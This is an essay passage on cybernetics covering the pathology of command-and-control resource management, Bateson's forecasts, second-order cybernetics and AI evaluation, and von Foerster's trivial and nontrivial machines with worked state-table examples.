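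The Great Lakes fisheries fit this pattern. Before 1930, crews heavily fished lake sturgeon, Lake Erie herring and Lake Huron whitefish. In each case, catches stayed high for a long time and then dropped suddenly, and the fish did not return to their earlier numbers when fishing eased. Holling thought fishing had also made the lake trout vulnerable to collapse. Many people blamed the sea lamprey, a parasitic invader, but he wrote that "if it had not been the lamprey, it would have been something else."

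Narrow control later worked better than that remark suggests. Starting in 1958, managers poisoned lamprey larvae in the streams where they hatch, which cut lamprey numbers by about 90 percent. With restocking and limits on fishing, lake trout recovered in most of Lake Superior. But managers have to keep poisoning the larvae. When the pandemic reduced treatments in 2020 and 2021, lamprey numbers rose again.

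### The pathology of command and control

In 1973 Holling wrote only that managing for a steady maximum catch "might" reduce resilience. He and the conservation biologist Gary Meffe later made this into a general theory in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996). They argued that managers treat a problem as "well-bounded, clearly defined, relatively simple" when nature is none of these. The managers' control succeeds at first and reduces the system's natural variation. People invest on the assumption that the success will last, while the system loses resilience. A shock that it would once have absorbed then does great damage. As a remedy, Holling and Meffe proposed a "Golden Rule" of keeping "critical types and ranges of natural variation".

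In *The Pathology of Command and Control*, Cox (2016) combined this argument with similar ones by the political scientist James Scott and the anthropologist James Acheson into a testable causal diagram. Part of the diagram shows how managers become locked into an approach. Scott's example was German foresters who planted a single species of conifer and then had to provide nest boxes for the birds that had lived in hollow trees. They also raised ant colonies and brought back spiders, but kept the single species.

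Cox also records the objection that pursuing one goal can protect a whole system if the goal depends on the system's other parts. This is why American law often protects a habitat by protecting one endangered species. Another problem is that the three works illustrate the theory mostly with failures. These examples can explain how control fails, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

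### Fire suppression

North American forests are probably the best-studied case. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a policy of putting out every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. Many dry pine forests had previously burned every decade or two in low fires that cleared needles and saplings but left the large trees alive. Without those fires, fuel builds up and makes later fires harder to stop.

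*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a second effect of suppression, one that doesn't depend on fuel buildup. Crews can put out mild fires more easily than intense ones, so the fires that escape are mostly intense. Suppose that without suppression a region would have 90 mild fires burning 10 hectares each and 10 severe fires burning 100 hectares each. Severe fire would account for 1,000 of the 1,900 hectares burned, or 53 percent. If crews put out all the mild fires and none of the severe ones, that share rises to 100 percent, even though the area burned severely is still 1,000 hectares.

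To measure this effect, Kreider and colleagues simulated thousands of fires with the same weather, fuel and ignitions but different levels of suppression. Under the heaviest suppression, more than twice as much of each fire burned at high severity as with no suppression. Average severity rose as much as it would from 102 years of projected drying. The largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of the burned area, compared with 4 percent without suppression. Suppression still reduced the total area burned, but that area grew faster as the simulated climate dried, doubling every 14 years instead of every 39.

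The simulation also included crews who concentrated on the more intense fires and let more of the mild ones burn. Under this policy, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was 17 percent lower than with no suppression. A purposive policy can therefore do better than leaving fires alone if it puts out the right ones. These results come from a model and are difficult to check in the field because almost no landscape is free of firefighting.

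Tree rings provide some evidence from real forests. In *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests*, Parks, Guiterman and colleagues (2025) compared recent fires with fire scars from before 1880 at more than 1,800 sites. Many forests still burn less than they used to, and fires were as widespread in some past years as in even the worst recent ones. But in many places the severity of recent fires is unprecedented, as Holling and Meffe's theory predicts.

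Drier air is a rival explanation to fire suppression. Philip Higuera and John Abatzoglou found that it accounted for 56 percent of the variability in burned area in the western United States from 1984 to 2020. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold* (2026) cites this result alongside the legacy of suppression. The two causes reinforce each other, since dry air does more harm where suppression has let fuel build up. Suppression matters less in cold, high-elevation forests that have always burned rarely and severely.

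### Spraying the spruce budworm

The spruce budworm is a caterpillar that eats the needles of fir and spruce in eastern Canada. It is rare for decades and then multiplies until it kills most of the mature fir. Holling counted six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch, and each outbreak reverses this. The forest has low stability but high resilience, because the fluctuations keep all three kinds of tree in it.

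Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, modeled the insect with an equation that in simplified units reads:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/q) − x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the density of budworms, r is how fast they multiply, and q is the highest density the foliage can feed. The last term is the number eaten by predators, which levels off once the predators are full. With r = 0.5 and q = 10, the population stops changing at densities of about 0.7, 2 and 7.3. If it starts below 2, predators keep it low and it settles at 0.7, but if it starts above 2, it outgrows them and settles at 7.3.

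As the forest matures, predators have more foliage to search, which has the same effect as raising r. Once r exceeds about 0.56, the low resting point disappears and an outbreak begins without any other trigger. The outbreak ends only when r falls below about 0.38, which happens when the trees die. Spraying kills budworms but saves the foliage that keeps r high, so the insects multiply again whenever the spraying stops.

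New Brunswick began spraying its forests with DDT in 1952 to control spruce budworm. Holling (1981) judged that budworm control and firefighting had both succeeded in the short term but had left forests vulnerable to costlier and more extensive outbreaks than any before. The budworm outbreak of the 1970s was enormous, but outbreaks occurred long before spraying began, and logging and fire protection had also favored fir, which budworm feed on. Nova Scotia decided not to spray Cape Breton Island in the 1970s and lost most of the island's mature fir, so spraying did save trees elsewhere.

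Managers have since changed their methods. Rhainds and Therrien (2025), in *Cost-Effective Monitoring of Spruce Budworm Larvae*, describe using a microbial insecticide to keep trees alive and deciding where to spray by a threshold of 20 overwintering larvae per branch. Another Canadian program sprays growing populations before they reach outbreak levels. In the model, this means keeping x below 2. Early spraying may work for a long time, but that threshold falls as the fir matures. The moths also travel hundreds of kilometers, as *An integrated framework to identify and characterize regional‐scale insect dispersal* (2026) reports, so one province's success depends partly on its neighbors.

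### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island, between Tasmania and Antarctica, is often cited as a warning about removing one species. Nineteenth-century sealers brought cats and rabbits there. By the late 1970s the island had more than 100,000 rabbits, and managers introduced the myxoma virus, which reduced them to perhaps a fifth of that. The cats were killing tens of thousands of seabirds a year, so rangers eradicated them, killing the last one in 2000. Rabbits then returned to roughly their earlier numbers and stripped the vegetation from many slopes.

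Dana Bergstrom and her colleagues argued in 2009 that removing the cats had caused this damage, because cats had helped keep the rabbits down. John Dowding and his colleagues replied the same year that rabbits had done similar damage when cats were still present. They put more weight on the fact that managers had been releasing the virus less often. Both changes happened within a few years on a single island, so their effects are hard to separate. If Dowding is right, the rabbits returned because managers relaxed one form of control, and removing the cats was a smaller mistake than the warning suggests.

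Australia responded with a larger plan, costing about 24 million Australian dollars, to remove rabbits, rats and mice together. Staff released a second rabbit virus, dropped poison bait from helicopters and hunted the last rabbits with dogs. The bait also killed more than 2,000 native birds. The government declared the island free of these pests in 2014, and its grasses and burrowing seabirds have been recovering. This plan was as purposive as the first, but it took account of how the species affected each other.

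### Eradications that worked

The record for islands in general is good. In 2022 Dena Spatz and her colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from 998 islands, and 88 percent succeeded. Managers tend to choose islands they expect to clear, and success here means only that the invader is gone. But in 2016 Holly Jones and her colleagues looked at what happened to native animals after such removals and found benefits for 236 species on 181 islands.

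Smallpox is an even clearer counterexample. It still infected 10 to 15 million people a year when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967, and the last natural infection occurred in 1977. The virus had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to find, and vaccination gave lasting protection. Health workers could therefore vaccinate the people around each case without having to reach everyone. Ending routine vaccination later left people with less protection against mpox, a related disease, but this harm is tiny compared with that of smallpox.

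The WHO's campaign against malaria, which began in 1955 and relied on DDT, had a similarly narrow aim. It eliminated the disease from several countries, but mosquitoes became resistant and money ran short. The WHO gave up the goal of global eradication in 1969.

In 2011, rinderpest, a cattle disease that also killed wild animals, became the second disease that people had eradicated. Vaccinating cattle had already cleared it from the Serengeti in the 1960s. The number of wildebeest there then grew from about 250,000 to more than a million. They ate grass that would have fueled fires, so more trees grew. Bateson was right that changing one variable can alter a whole ecosystem, but few ecologists would say that the Serengeti was wrecked.

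### Bateson's own forecasts

In a 1969 lecture, "Pathologies of Epistemology", and in his Hawaii testimony the following year, Bateson made predictions specific enough to check. He called it "reasonably certain" that DDT had doomed all fish-eating birds, along with birds of prey and the birds that had eaten insect pests. He thought carnivorous fish might die out too. In a 1971 footnote, he conceded that mercury was more likely than DDT to make fish poisonous.

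DDT did great harm to birds, mostly because a breakdown product thinned their eggshells. The United States banned nearly all uses in 1972. Wildlife officials had counted 417 nesting pairs of bald eagles in the lower 48 states in 1963, and estimated more than 71,000 in 2019. Protection from shooting also helped the eagles, and breeders released thousands of captive-bred peregrine falcons. The best evidence of the ban's effect comes from James Grier, who followed bald eagles in northwestern Ontario. The number of young per breeding area fell from 1.26 in 1966 to 0.46 in 1974, then rose to 1.12 by 1981 as the residues declined.

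Bateson's forecast was therefore wrong, in large part because of regulation. He had not made it conditional on continued use of DDT, since he expected the chemical to circulate for twenty years even after an immediate ban. He was supporting a bill to create an environmental office that he hoped would look beyond ad hoc measures, but banning one chemical was an ad hoc measure that worked. He still had a point about underlying causes, because farmers switched to other insecticides, some of them more immediately poisonous to people.

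Bateson also told the 1969 audience that the "compulsion to save individual lives" had made world famine possible in the immediate future. Terrible famines followed in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, but there was no world famine. Alex de Waal, who studies famine, calculated that great famines killed more than 900,000 people a year on average between 1870 and 1980, and about 75,000 a year over the next 35 years. Deaths fell because plant breeders, fertilizer and irrigation raised harvests, governments improved relief, and fewer regimes starved their own people. Environmental regulation had little to do with it. Much of the work that reduced famine was conscious purpose of the kind Bateson distrusted. It also did damage he would have recognized, such as lowering the water table in India's Punjab.

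Bateson's broadest forecast was "perhaps an even chance" of getting through twenty years with no disaster worse than "the mere destruction of a nation or group of nations". Nothing worse happened by 1989, but one outcome can't refute a forecast of 50 percent. If a more hopeful observer had put the chance at 90 percent, the outcome would favor that forecast over Bateson's only modestly, by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

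### From balance to several stable states

When Bateson spoke of the balance of an oak wood, many ecologists still assumed that an undisturbed system settles at one equilibrium. Some also believed that more links between species make a web more stable. In the early 1970s Robert May showed mathematically that randomly assembled systems generally become less stable as they grow more complex. Holling added that a system can have several domains of attraction and that random events can push it from one to another.

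The experimental evidence for this is mixed. In 2005 Arne Schröder and his colleagues reviewed 35 experiments and found that 21 were proper tests. Of those, 13 supported alternative stable states and 8 did not. In 2020 Helmut Hillebrand and his colleagues examined more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change and rarely found a clear threshold. Abrupt shifts do happen, as in the fisheries, but nobody can assume that a particular ecosystem is close to one.

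This weakens Bateson's claim that any interference will probably upset the balance. A resilient system absorbs many disturbances, and there may be no single balance to upset. But it strengthens his warning about success, since a system can look healthy for decades while its domain of attraction shrinks. Guddemi finds that Bateson's work mixes three pictures of nature: forgiving, resilient, and prone to cascades. The mixture is realistic, but it is compatible with almost any outcome unless someone specifies in advance which picture applies.

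Leaving nature alone is also less attractive when an ecosystem can have several stable states. Holling described grazing land in the western United States where mesquite had replaced grass. In a 17-year experiment, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back once the trees were using most of the water, so people had to cut back the trees.

### When narrow control fails and when it works

Narrow control tends to fail when it suppresses a disturbance but lets what feeds it keep growing. Fighting fires preserves fuel and spraying budworm preserves foliage, so each success leaves more for the next fire or outbreak to consume. Narrow control is also risky when the disturbance was useful. Low fires thinned the pines, and *Pairing Spruce Budworm Control and Minimal Understory Perturbations* (2026) notes that budworm outbreaks can foster plant diversity. Control is also harder when the target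 can evolve or return from outside, as mosquitoes and moths do.

Most of the successful interventions removed something recent, such as a pesticide or an invasive rat, that few native species had come to depend on. Smallpox was ancient, but people could eliminate it completely, so the effort could end before it created a lasting dependence. Lamprey control shows that a permanent effort can also work if someone keeps funding it and monitoring the results.

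Managers seldom know beforehand which kind of case they have. In adaptive management, they treat policies as experiments and revise them. Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management a Personal History*, trace this approach to the 1973 paper on resilience. It suits a fishery, where managers can lower the quota after a bad year's catch. It helps less with firefighting, because a policy can look successful for fifty years before the accumulated fuel burns.

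## Second-order cybernetics: the observer inside the system

The equation for spruce budworm covers the insects, their predators and the foliage, but not the officials who decide when to spray. Those officials are part of the same feedback loops, because an outbreak leads them to spray and the spraying affects the next outbreak. A first-order description treats the forest as a feedback system without its observers, whereas a second-order description also includes the people who study or manage it. Von Foerster drew this distinction in 1974, calling the first the cybernetics of "observed systems" and the second the cybernetics of "observing systems".

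The worry behind second-order cybernetics is older than the field. In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm*, Mick Ashby (2022) quotes a 1955 journal entry by his grandfather, W. Ross Ashby. The elder Ashby wrote that because he had to think with a mammalian brain, he would probably find in the world only what that brain let him find. He expected to discover eventually that he was looking "at the underside of my own cortex".

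### Mead's questions for her own society

Mead gave her address "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" in 1967, at the first symposium of the American Society for Cybernetics. Annenberg School for Communication's *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (2017) places it in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Many writers date it to 1968, when the proceedings came out. Mead recalled that the people at the first Macy conferences had hoped for a common language that would let different disciplines do research together. American Society for Cybernetics' *A quote from Margaret Mead's 1967 'Cybernetics of Cybernetics'* quotes her as saying, "Instead, the whole thing fragmented."

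Mead then asked the new society to apply its ideas to itself. In the passage reproduced by the American Society for Cybernetics (2010), she asked how many members the society wanted, which groups they should not come from, and how it would avoid growing steadily older until young people no longer wanted to join. She suggested that the founders might set a date for the society to end, which they could extend later. She had made a similar proposal in Atlanta in 1955, at a founding meeting of a society for general systems theory. Sweeting relates that she remembered people laughing and asking whether she meant that they should think about themselves.

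Von Foerster chose the famous title. According to Sweeting, Mead had left her remarks untitled, and von Foerster, who was editing the proceedings, could not reach her because she was away on fieldwork. Glanville's *The purpose of cybernetics* says that von Foerster also supplied the briefing for her talk. Even if he did, the proposal was Mead's, since she had made it twelve years earlier.

The American Society for Cybernetics' *Context*, written for a competition to find better ways of running the organization, acknowledges that Mead's suggestion had received little attention, although her title had become the name of a field. A former membership chair replied that he had automated the yearly membership drive.

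Krippendorff, a communication scholar who heard Mead's address, thought von Foerster had narrowed its point. Sweeting reports that Krippendorff understood Mead to be asking cyberneticians to take responsibility for how their systems were changing society, whereas von Foerster concentrated on how an individual observes. In *Cybernetics's Reflexive Turns*, Krippendorff suggests that second-order cybernetics may have sidelined other ways for cyberneticians to include themselves in their own theories.

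### The box and the camera

Bateson and Mead explained the difference with a drawing in a conversation that Stewart Brand published in CoEvolution Quarterly (1976). An engineer draws a box with one arrow in and one arrow out, then studies how the input affects the output. Bateson pointed out that a circuit has an input and an output only when somebody cuts it. In the uncut circuit, what leaves the box travels through the surroundings and comes back, and the engineer is somewhere on that path. Brand suggested that the engineer stood outside the box and Wiener inside it, and Bateson and Mead placed themselves inside with Wiener.

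Leaving the observer out of the circuit is often harmless. Someone testing a pump can ignore her own effect on it because the pump does not respond to her conclusions. An analyst who predicts that a bank will fail can't ignore her effect on the bank, since depositors who read the prediction may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

Bateson and Mead disagreed about what being inside the system requires of a researcher. In the same conversation, Bateson complained about cameras that run unattended on tripods. He thought a film record should be an art form, and that no record is unaltered anyway. Mead replied that other people needed access to the material as close as possible to the researcher's own. I find her view consistent with her 1967 address. Someone still chooses where to put the tripod, but a later researcher can see that choice and use the film to check the first researcher's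 conclusions.

### What follows from including the observer

Von Foerster (1991) set out the consequences in a Paris lecture, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*. He began with the scientific principle that an observer's properties must not enter the description of what he observes. He called this nonsensical because observing and describing are themselves properties of the observer, and without them there would be no description. He added that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain. A complete theory would therefore have to account for its own writing, and its writer would have to account for himself.

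This proves that every description has a describer, but scientists who want objectivity usually ask only that different observers get the same result. They sometimes achieve this by studying the observer. In 1796 the British Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant who recorded stars crossing a wire about eight-tenths of a second later than he did. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel later found that such differences were common even among skilled observers. Astronomers then made their results more objective by including the observer in the description, measuring each person's typical difference and correcting for it.

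Including the observer also changes the idea of control. A thermostat turns a heater on and off, but the heater's warmth makes the thermostat switch, so Glanville held that each controls the other. The person who sets the dial is also part of the loop, because she turns it up when she feels cold. Von Foerster wanted social cybernetics to let an observer who enters a system choose his own purpose rather than be assigned one. Mutual control can still be unequal, as it was between Goebbels and the German public.

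Von Foerster's third consequence was that people could no longer use objectivity to avoid responsibility. He compared this use of objectivity to the excuses of officials who say they were told to do something or had no choice. His example was an expert who declares a murderer insane. Von Foerster thought nobody could know whether the man was insane, so the expert was responsible for that judgment.

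Experts should answer for their diagnoses, but objective evidence can also make responsibility harder to escape. The strontium-90 in the baby teeth that Commoner's committee collected put pressure on governments because another laboratory could have measured it and found the same amount. Officials could have resisted that pressure more easily if they had been able to dismiss the figures as the committee's own construction.

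### Halve it and add one

Von Foerster used simple arithmetic to explain how an observer could arrive at a stable world. His rule was to halve a number, add one, and repeat with the result. Starting from 4 gives 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, while starting from −10 gives −4, −1, 0.5, 1.25 and so on. Both sequences approach 2. Each step halves the distance to 2, as in the engine whose governor corrected half the error at each step. The engine's builder chose its speed, but the number 2 follows from the rule itself, because halving 2 and adding one gives 2 again.

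Mathematicians call a value that an operation leaves unchanged a fixed point. Von Foerster called it an eigenvalue, from the German *eigen*, meaning "own", and he called the corresponding stable pattern of action an eigenbehavior. In a 1976 paper for the psychologist Jean Piaget's eightieth birthday, he proposed that objects arise in a similar way. A child who handles a ball changes what she sees and feels, which changes how she moves her hands next. On his account, the word "ball" stands for the stable behavior that this cycle settles into.

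A study published by Richard Held and Alan Hein in 1963 gives good evidence that action matters to perception. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except during sessions in a small carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to avoid an apparent drop. The passive ones caught up after about two days of moving freely in the light.

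The arithmetic shows that repeating an operation can lead to the same result from different starting points, so two people who begin with different impressions could come to agree. But not every rule settles on one result. "Double it and subtract two" also leaves 2 unchanged, yet it takes 3 to 4, then 6, then 10. "Subtract it from ten" alternates between 3 and 7 forever. To apply the arithmetic to perception, someone would have to show that perception follows a rule that settles.

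The arithmetic also does not show that objects are only products of the observer. If the rule is "halve it and add three", the results approach 6 instead of 2. Suppose the halving represents the perceiver and the added number the world. The stable value then depends on both, so a perceiver whose results approach 6 has learned something about the world. Von Foerster's example is therefore compatible with the realism he wanted to replace.

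The economist Herbert Simon applied the same mathematics in 1954 to election forecasts that influence voters. Suppose a candidate will receive 30 percent of the vote plus half of whatever share a published forecast predicts. If the pollster publishes 50 percent, the candidate gets 55, and a forecast of 55 produces 57.5. Although the pollster is inside the system, only a forecast of 60 remains correct after voters read it, because it produces a vote of 60. Simon showed that such a forecast exists as long as the vote responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

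### Relativism and self-refutation

Critics ask why anyone should prefer one description to another if every description depends on its describer. Von Foerster sometimes invited this question, as when he told of a friend who had grown up in Marrakesh on the street between the Jewish and Arab quarters. When von Foerster asked which side had been right, the friend answered that both were, and that the problem was trust rather than truth. That is good advice for neighbors with different religions, but neighbors who disagree about who owns a well also need to know what the deed says.

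Von Foerster replied that only some questions are open in this way. A question is decidable if its framework already fixes the answer, as with whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2. He thought people could choose an answer only when a question was undecidable in principle, and that they then had to take responsibility for their choice. One such question was whether a person is apart from the universe and watches it through a peephole, or is part of it and so changes it by acting.

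Von Foerster's distinction between decidable and undecidable questions answers the charge that he treated everything as a matter of choice, but he drew the boundary badly. He counted the origin of the universe as undecidable, partly because nobody was there to watch. But the faint radiation left over from the early universe and the ages of the oldest stars rule out a creation five thousand years ago, unless we assume that the creator planted the evidence.

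Ernst von Glasersfeld, a philosopher close to von Foerster, offered a better defense. He compared knowledge to a key, which can open a lock without resembling it. Several different keys may work, so a theory's success doesn't prove that it copies reality. But most keys fail because they don't fit the lock. A theory can likewise be wrong, which a thorough relativist cannot explain.

Critics charge that the claim about describers refutes itself because it must also apply to itself. If it means only that every claim has an author, it applies to itself harmlessly, since a claim with an author can still be true. If it means that no description is more accurate than another, it is no more accurate than its denial. Von Foerster avoided the contradiction by presenting the observer's place in the universe as a choice, which he said people on both sides make without noticing. But if it is a choice,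 he could not also say that the other side was mistaken, and earlier in the same lecture he had called its central principle nonsensical.

### Higher orders and thin results

Once a description includes its observer, someone else can observe that observer, and so on. Von Foerster denied in 1990 that a third order would add anything, because concepts already apply to themselves at the second order. Glanville argued that a person who describes a second-order system with detachment is observing it in the ordinary first-order way, so the supposed third order is just the first.

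These replies explain why nobody needs a new kind of cybernetics for each added observer, but they do not make the description complete. Like Bateson's television set, an observer who includes herself in it still leaves some of herself out. She can include what matters for a given purpose, such as her fee or her power to dismiss someone.

The complaint about results is harder to answer. Engineers could use Maxwell's analysis to work out which governors would hold an engine steady, and second-order cybernetics has produced nothing comparable. Its clearest influence has been on practice. In the 1980s, the Norwegian psychiatrist Tom Andersen began letting families listen while a team of therapists discussed them, so the families could observe their observers. Sweeting thinks the conversational conferences that Glanville organized taught cybernetics better than lectures did, though he also remembers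 them as frustrating, and he is judging as a participant, without a comparison group.

Glanville held that cybernetics is a way of acting as well as a subject to study, and that it is too linear to speak of "applying" a theory to the world. But ways of acting also have consequences, which researchers can study. They can ask whether families who hear the therapists' discussion do better than families who don't, and they would learn more about the method from the result than from its consistency with cybernetic theory.

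*Von Foerster's ideas*, a critical essay, raises a related problem. A system in the usual sense follows regular rules, so if its members keep changing the rules, little remains for a theory to describe. This conclusion is too strong, because rules can also change in regular ways, as when a parliament follows a fixed procedure for amending a constitution. But second-order cyberneticians still need to say what stays regular.

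### Models before observers

Mick Ashby blames part of the trouble on the word "observing". Somebody may observe a system to model it, audit it or enforce a law, and von Foerster's definition covers all of these. Other cyberneticians proposed their own definitions. Pask, for instance, contrasted the purpose of a model with the purpose of the modeler. Mick Ashby thinks that von Foerster's 1974 definition split cybernetics into a science and a philosophy, and that the philosophy came to dominate.

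He proposes starting with models instead. A first-order regulator has a purpose, a model of what it regulates, an observer that supplies the model with data, a means of deciding, and a channel through which it acts. The purpose determines the model. For example, a butcher needs a much simpler model of a pig's brain than a neurologist does. The model then determines what to observe, so the observer becomes a minor component, like a computer's keyboard.

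A second-order regulator also has a model of itself. Mick Ashby's example is the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. It needs a model of the economy, and it also has to know when it will next meet, because a decision that must last six months may differ from one that must last six weeks. A third-order regulator adds a model of which situations are ethically acceptable. This gives the third order a definite function, which neither von Foerster nor Glanville thought it could have.

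The scheme is clearer than von Foerster's and easier to build from, but it relies heavily on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby that every good regulator must be a model of its system. The theorem proves less than this wording suggests. Under its assumptions, the simplest of the best regulators responds consistently to each state of the system, but it need not contain anything like a map or a set of equations, and Watt's governor contains neither.

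Mick Ashby's scheme also leaves out much of what von Foerster wanted to include. The committee can model its own meeting schedule perfectly without asking why it counts inflation and not rents, or who chose its members. Pask's version includes those questions because it covers the modeler's purpose.

### "Second-order" in recent AI research

The same ambiguity appears in work on AI agents, programs in which a language model plans, uses software tools and reads the results over many steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, cite von Foerster for the idea that observers are not external to the systems they study. They then define a second-order regulator R′ as follows:

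R′: H → K(R)

Here R is an ordinary controller, H is the record of its performance, and K(R) is the set of control rules it could follow. R′ uses H to choose a rule from K(R). For example, if an agent has repeated the same failing command many times, R′ might detect this and switch to another strategy or ask a person for help.

This is a controller of a controller, which W. Ross Ashby described in *Design for a Brain* in 1952, more than twenty years before von Foerster's definition. In what Ashby called ultrastability, a fast loop handles ordinary disturbances, and a slower loop changes the fast one when it keeps failing. Wang and colleagues also describe ultrastability, but under a separate heading. Their R′ may be useful engineering, but it doesn't require the observer to be part of the system, because an engineer can watch both loops from outside.

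Wang and colleagues extend the term "second-order" to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the first model's further training. They treat the reward model as the second-order regulator and conclude that making it more accurate may help more than enlarging the model it trains. Strictly, the reward model only supplies the scores, and the training procedure uses them to change the first model's behavior.

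The larger difference from von Foerster is that they measure the reward model by its fidelity to "the true task objective", as if that objective existed apart from the people who judge. A second-order account in his sense would include those people, covering who chose them, what instructions they received, and whether using such models has changed what they prefer. Wang and colleagues likewise call recursive self-improvement, in which agents improve their own methods of improvement, an instance of von Foerster's idea. A stack of controllers is not enough to make it one, but it could be one if the agents' descriptions of themselves affected what they became.

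Johnson's doctoral thesis on evaluating AI, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), stays closer to the original meaning. She calls her approach enactivist, after a tradition that Varela helped to found, and argues that evaluations help create what they appear to measure. In her procedure, evaluators first write down their worldview and hypothesis, then identify the proxies they are assuming. This makes the observer part of the description, in a form that another researcher can inspect.

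In 2022 Johnson asked Google's language model LaMDA nearly equivalent questions about family, using words such as "important", "not important" and "unimportant", and the answers diverged. An evaluator who had tried only one wording could have mistaken the effect of that wording for the model's values. Johnson therefore averages over several wordings and reports a distribution of answers instead of a single verdict. The averaging resembles Bessel's correction for individual astronomers, since it treats the question's effect partly as an error to remove.

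She also argues that a model contains no fixed answers to be found. That is reasonable if it means that the answer depends on the question. But if two evaluators with opposite worldviews give an unchanged model the same prompt with the same settings, the model's answers will come from the same distribution. Their worldviews matter when they choose the prompt and interpret the result. They matter more if a developer trains the next model on those results, because the evaluators' choices then help determine what later evaluators will find.

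## Trivial and nontrivial machines

Johnson could compare LaMDA's answers to different wordings only if earlier questions had not changed its later answers. Von Foerster called a machine trivial if it always gives the same output for the same input, and nontrivial if its output also depends on an internal state that past inputs have changed. He concluded that an outside observer cannot work out how a nontrivial machine operates by testing it. If he was right, teachers can learn little about their students from examinations, and evaluators face the same limit with AI systems.

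### Two definitions and an example

Von Foerster's *Understanding Understanding* (2003), a collection of his essays, includes the 1970 paper in which he set out the mathematics. A machine in his sense is a set of rules, so the word can cover an animal or a person as well as a device. A trivial machine is a function from the input x to the output y:

y = f(x)

For example, a machine that adds 2 turns 5 into 7, and it will still do so after a million years on a shelf.

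A nontrivial machine has an internal state z and needs two functions:

y = f(x, z)

z′ = g(x, z)

The output function f determines the present output from the input and the current state. The state function g determines the next state, z′. If the state never changes or doesn't affect the output, the machine is trivial.

Suppose a machine has four buttons, A to D, four possible outputs, 1 to 4, and two states, I and II:

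| Input | Output in state I | Next state | Output in state II | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | I | 4 | II |
| B | 2 | II | 3 | I |
| C | 3 | I | 2 | I |
| D | 4 | II | 1 | II |

If it starts in state I, seven presses might go like this:

| Press | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before | I | I | II | II | I | I | II |
| Input | A | B | A | B | A | D | A |
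| Output | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Button A gives 1 on some presses and 4 on others, because B and D change the machine's state in between. Someone who pressed only A would get 1 every time and could easily mistake it for a trivial machine.

### Large numbers and four claims

A trivial machine with these buttons and outputs assigns one of four outputs to each of four inputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 such machines. The two-state table has eight cells, one for each pair of input and state. Each cell holds one of four outputs and one of two next states, giving eight possibilities per cell and 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible tables. Some of these are duplicates, since swapping the names of the two states gives the same machine.

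Von Foerster (1997), in *Lethology*, the text of a 1990 talk on education, calculated larger numbers. He kept to four letters as inputs and outputs, and treated each internal state as a rule for replacing letters. If he knew that the machine used four rules, he counted about 4.3 billion machines. If he knew only that two different letters never give the same result, there could be 24 rules, and without that assumption there could be 256. His formula counts the possible outputs but not the possible next states, so the full numbers are even larger:

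| Internal states | Von Foerster's formula | Next states included |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65,536 | 16,777,216 |
| 4 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 24 | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹⁰ |
| 256 | 3.2 × 10⁶¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10³⁰⁸² |

He estimated that a computer checking a million machines a second would need about 75 minutes to check all 4.3 billion. The 24-rule case would take far longer than the age of the universe.

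Von Foerster made four claims about nontrivial machines: their construction determines them, they depend on their history, nobody can identify them by analysis from outside, and they are unpredictable. The first is true of any machine with a fixed table, and the second is part of the definition of a nontrivial machine. Unpredictability depends on what the observer knows, and von Foerster grants that anyone who has the table can easily work out every output. He also showed that a machine fed its own outputs can settle into a repeating cycle, its eigenbehavior, which an observer can predict without knowing the table.

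The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about identification. Von Foerster liked to support it with a story about Ashby, who built a small machine with four inputs, four outputs and four states and gave it to graduate students who wanted to work with him. They tried all night to work it out and were still sitting there, "pale and green", at six in the morning. In the story, Ashby then told them that there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities, which is far more than the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible tables for a machine of this size. Von Foerster then mocked AI researchers for saying they would soon discover how the brain works, when the students could not work out a box this small.

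### When a tester can identify a machine

The number of possible tables matters only to someone who checks them one at a time, because each output rules out many tables at once. In the example above, the first press of A gives 1, which eliminates three quarters of the 16.8 million.

An observer who knows that the machine has at most two states can identify it with 15 presses:

| Presses | A | A | C | A | B | A | A | D | A | B | A | D | A | C | A |
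|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Since A gives 1 in one state and 4 in the other, each press of A shows which state the machine is in, and so which state the previous button left it in. The observer can therefore fill in all eight cells from the 15 answers. No test could be much shorter, because telling 16,777,216 possible tables apart takes at least 12 answers with four possible values each (4¹² = 16,777,216).

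The test works only because the observer knows the machine has at most two states. A machine with a third state that it enters after twenty presses of A would give the same 15 answers. In "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that for any finite experiment on an unknown machine, some other machine would have produced the same results. But he also proved that a finite experiment is enough if the observer knows a limit on the number of states and the machine can reach every state from every other.

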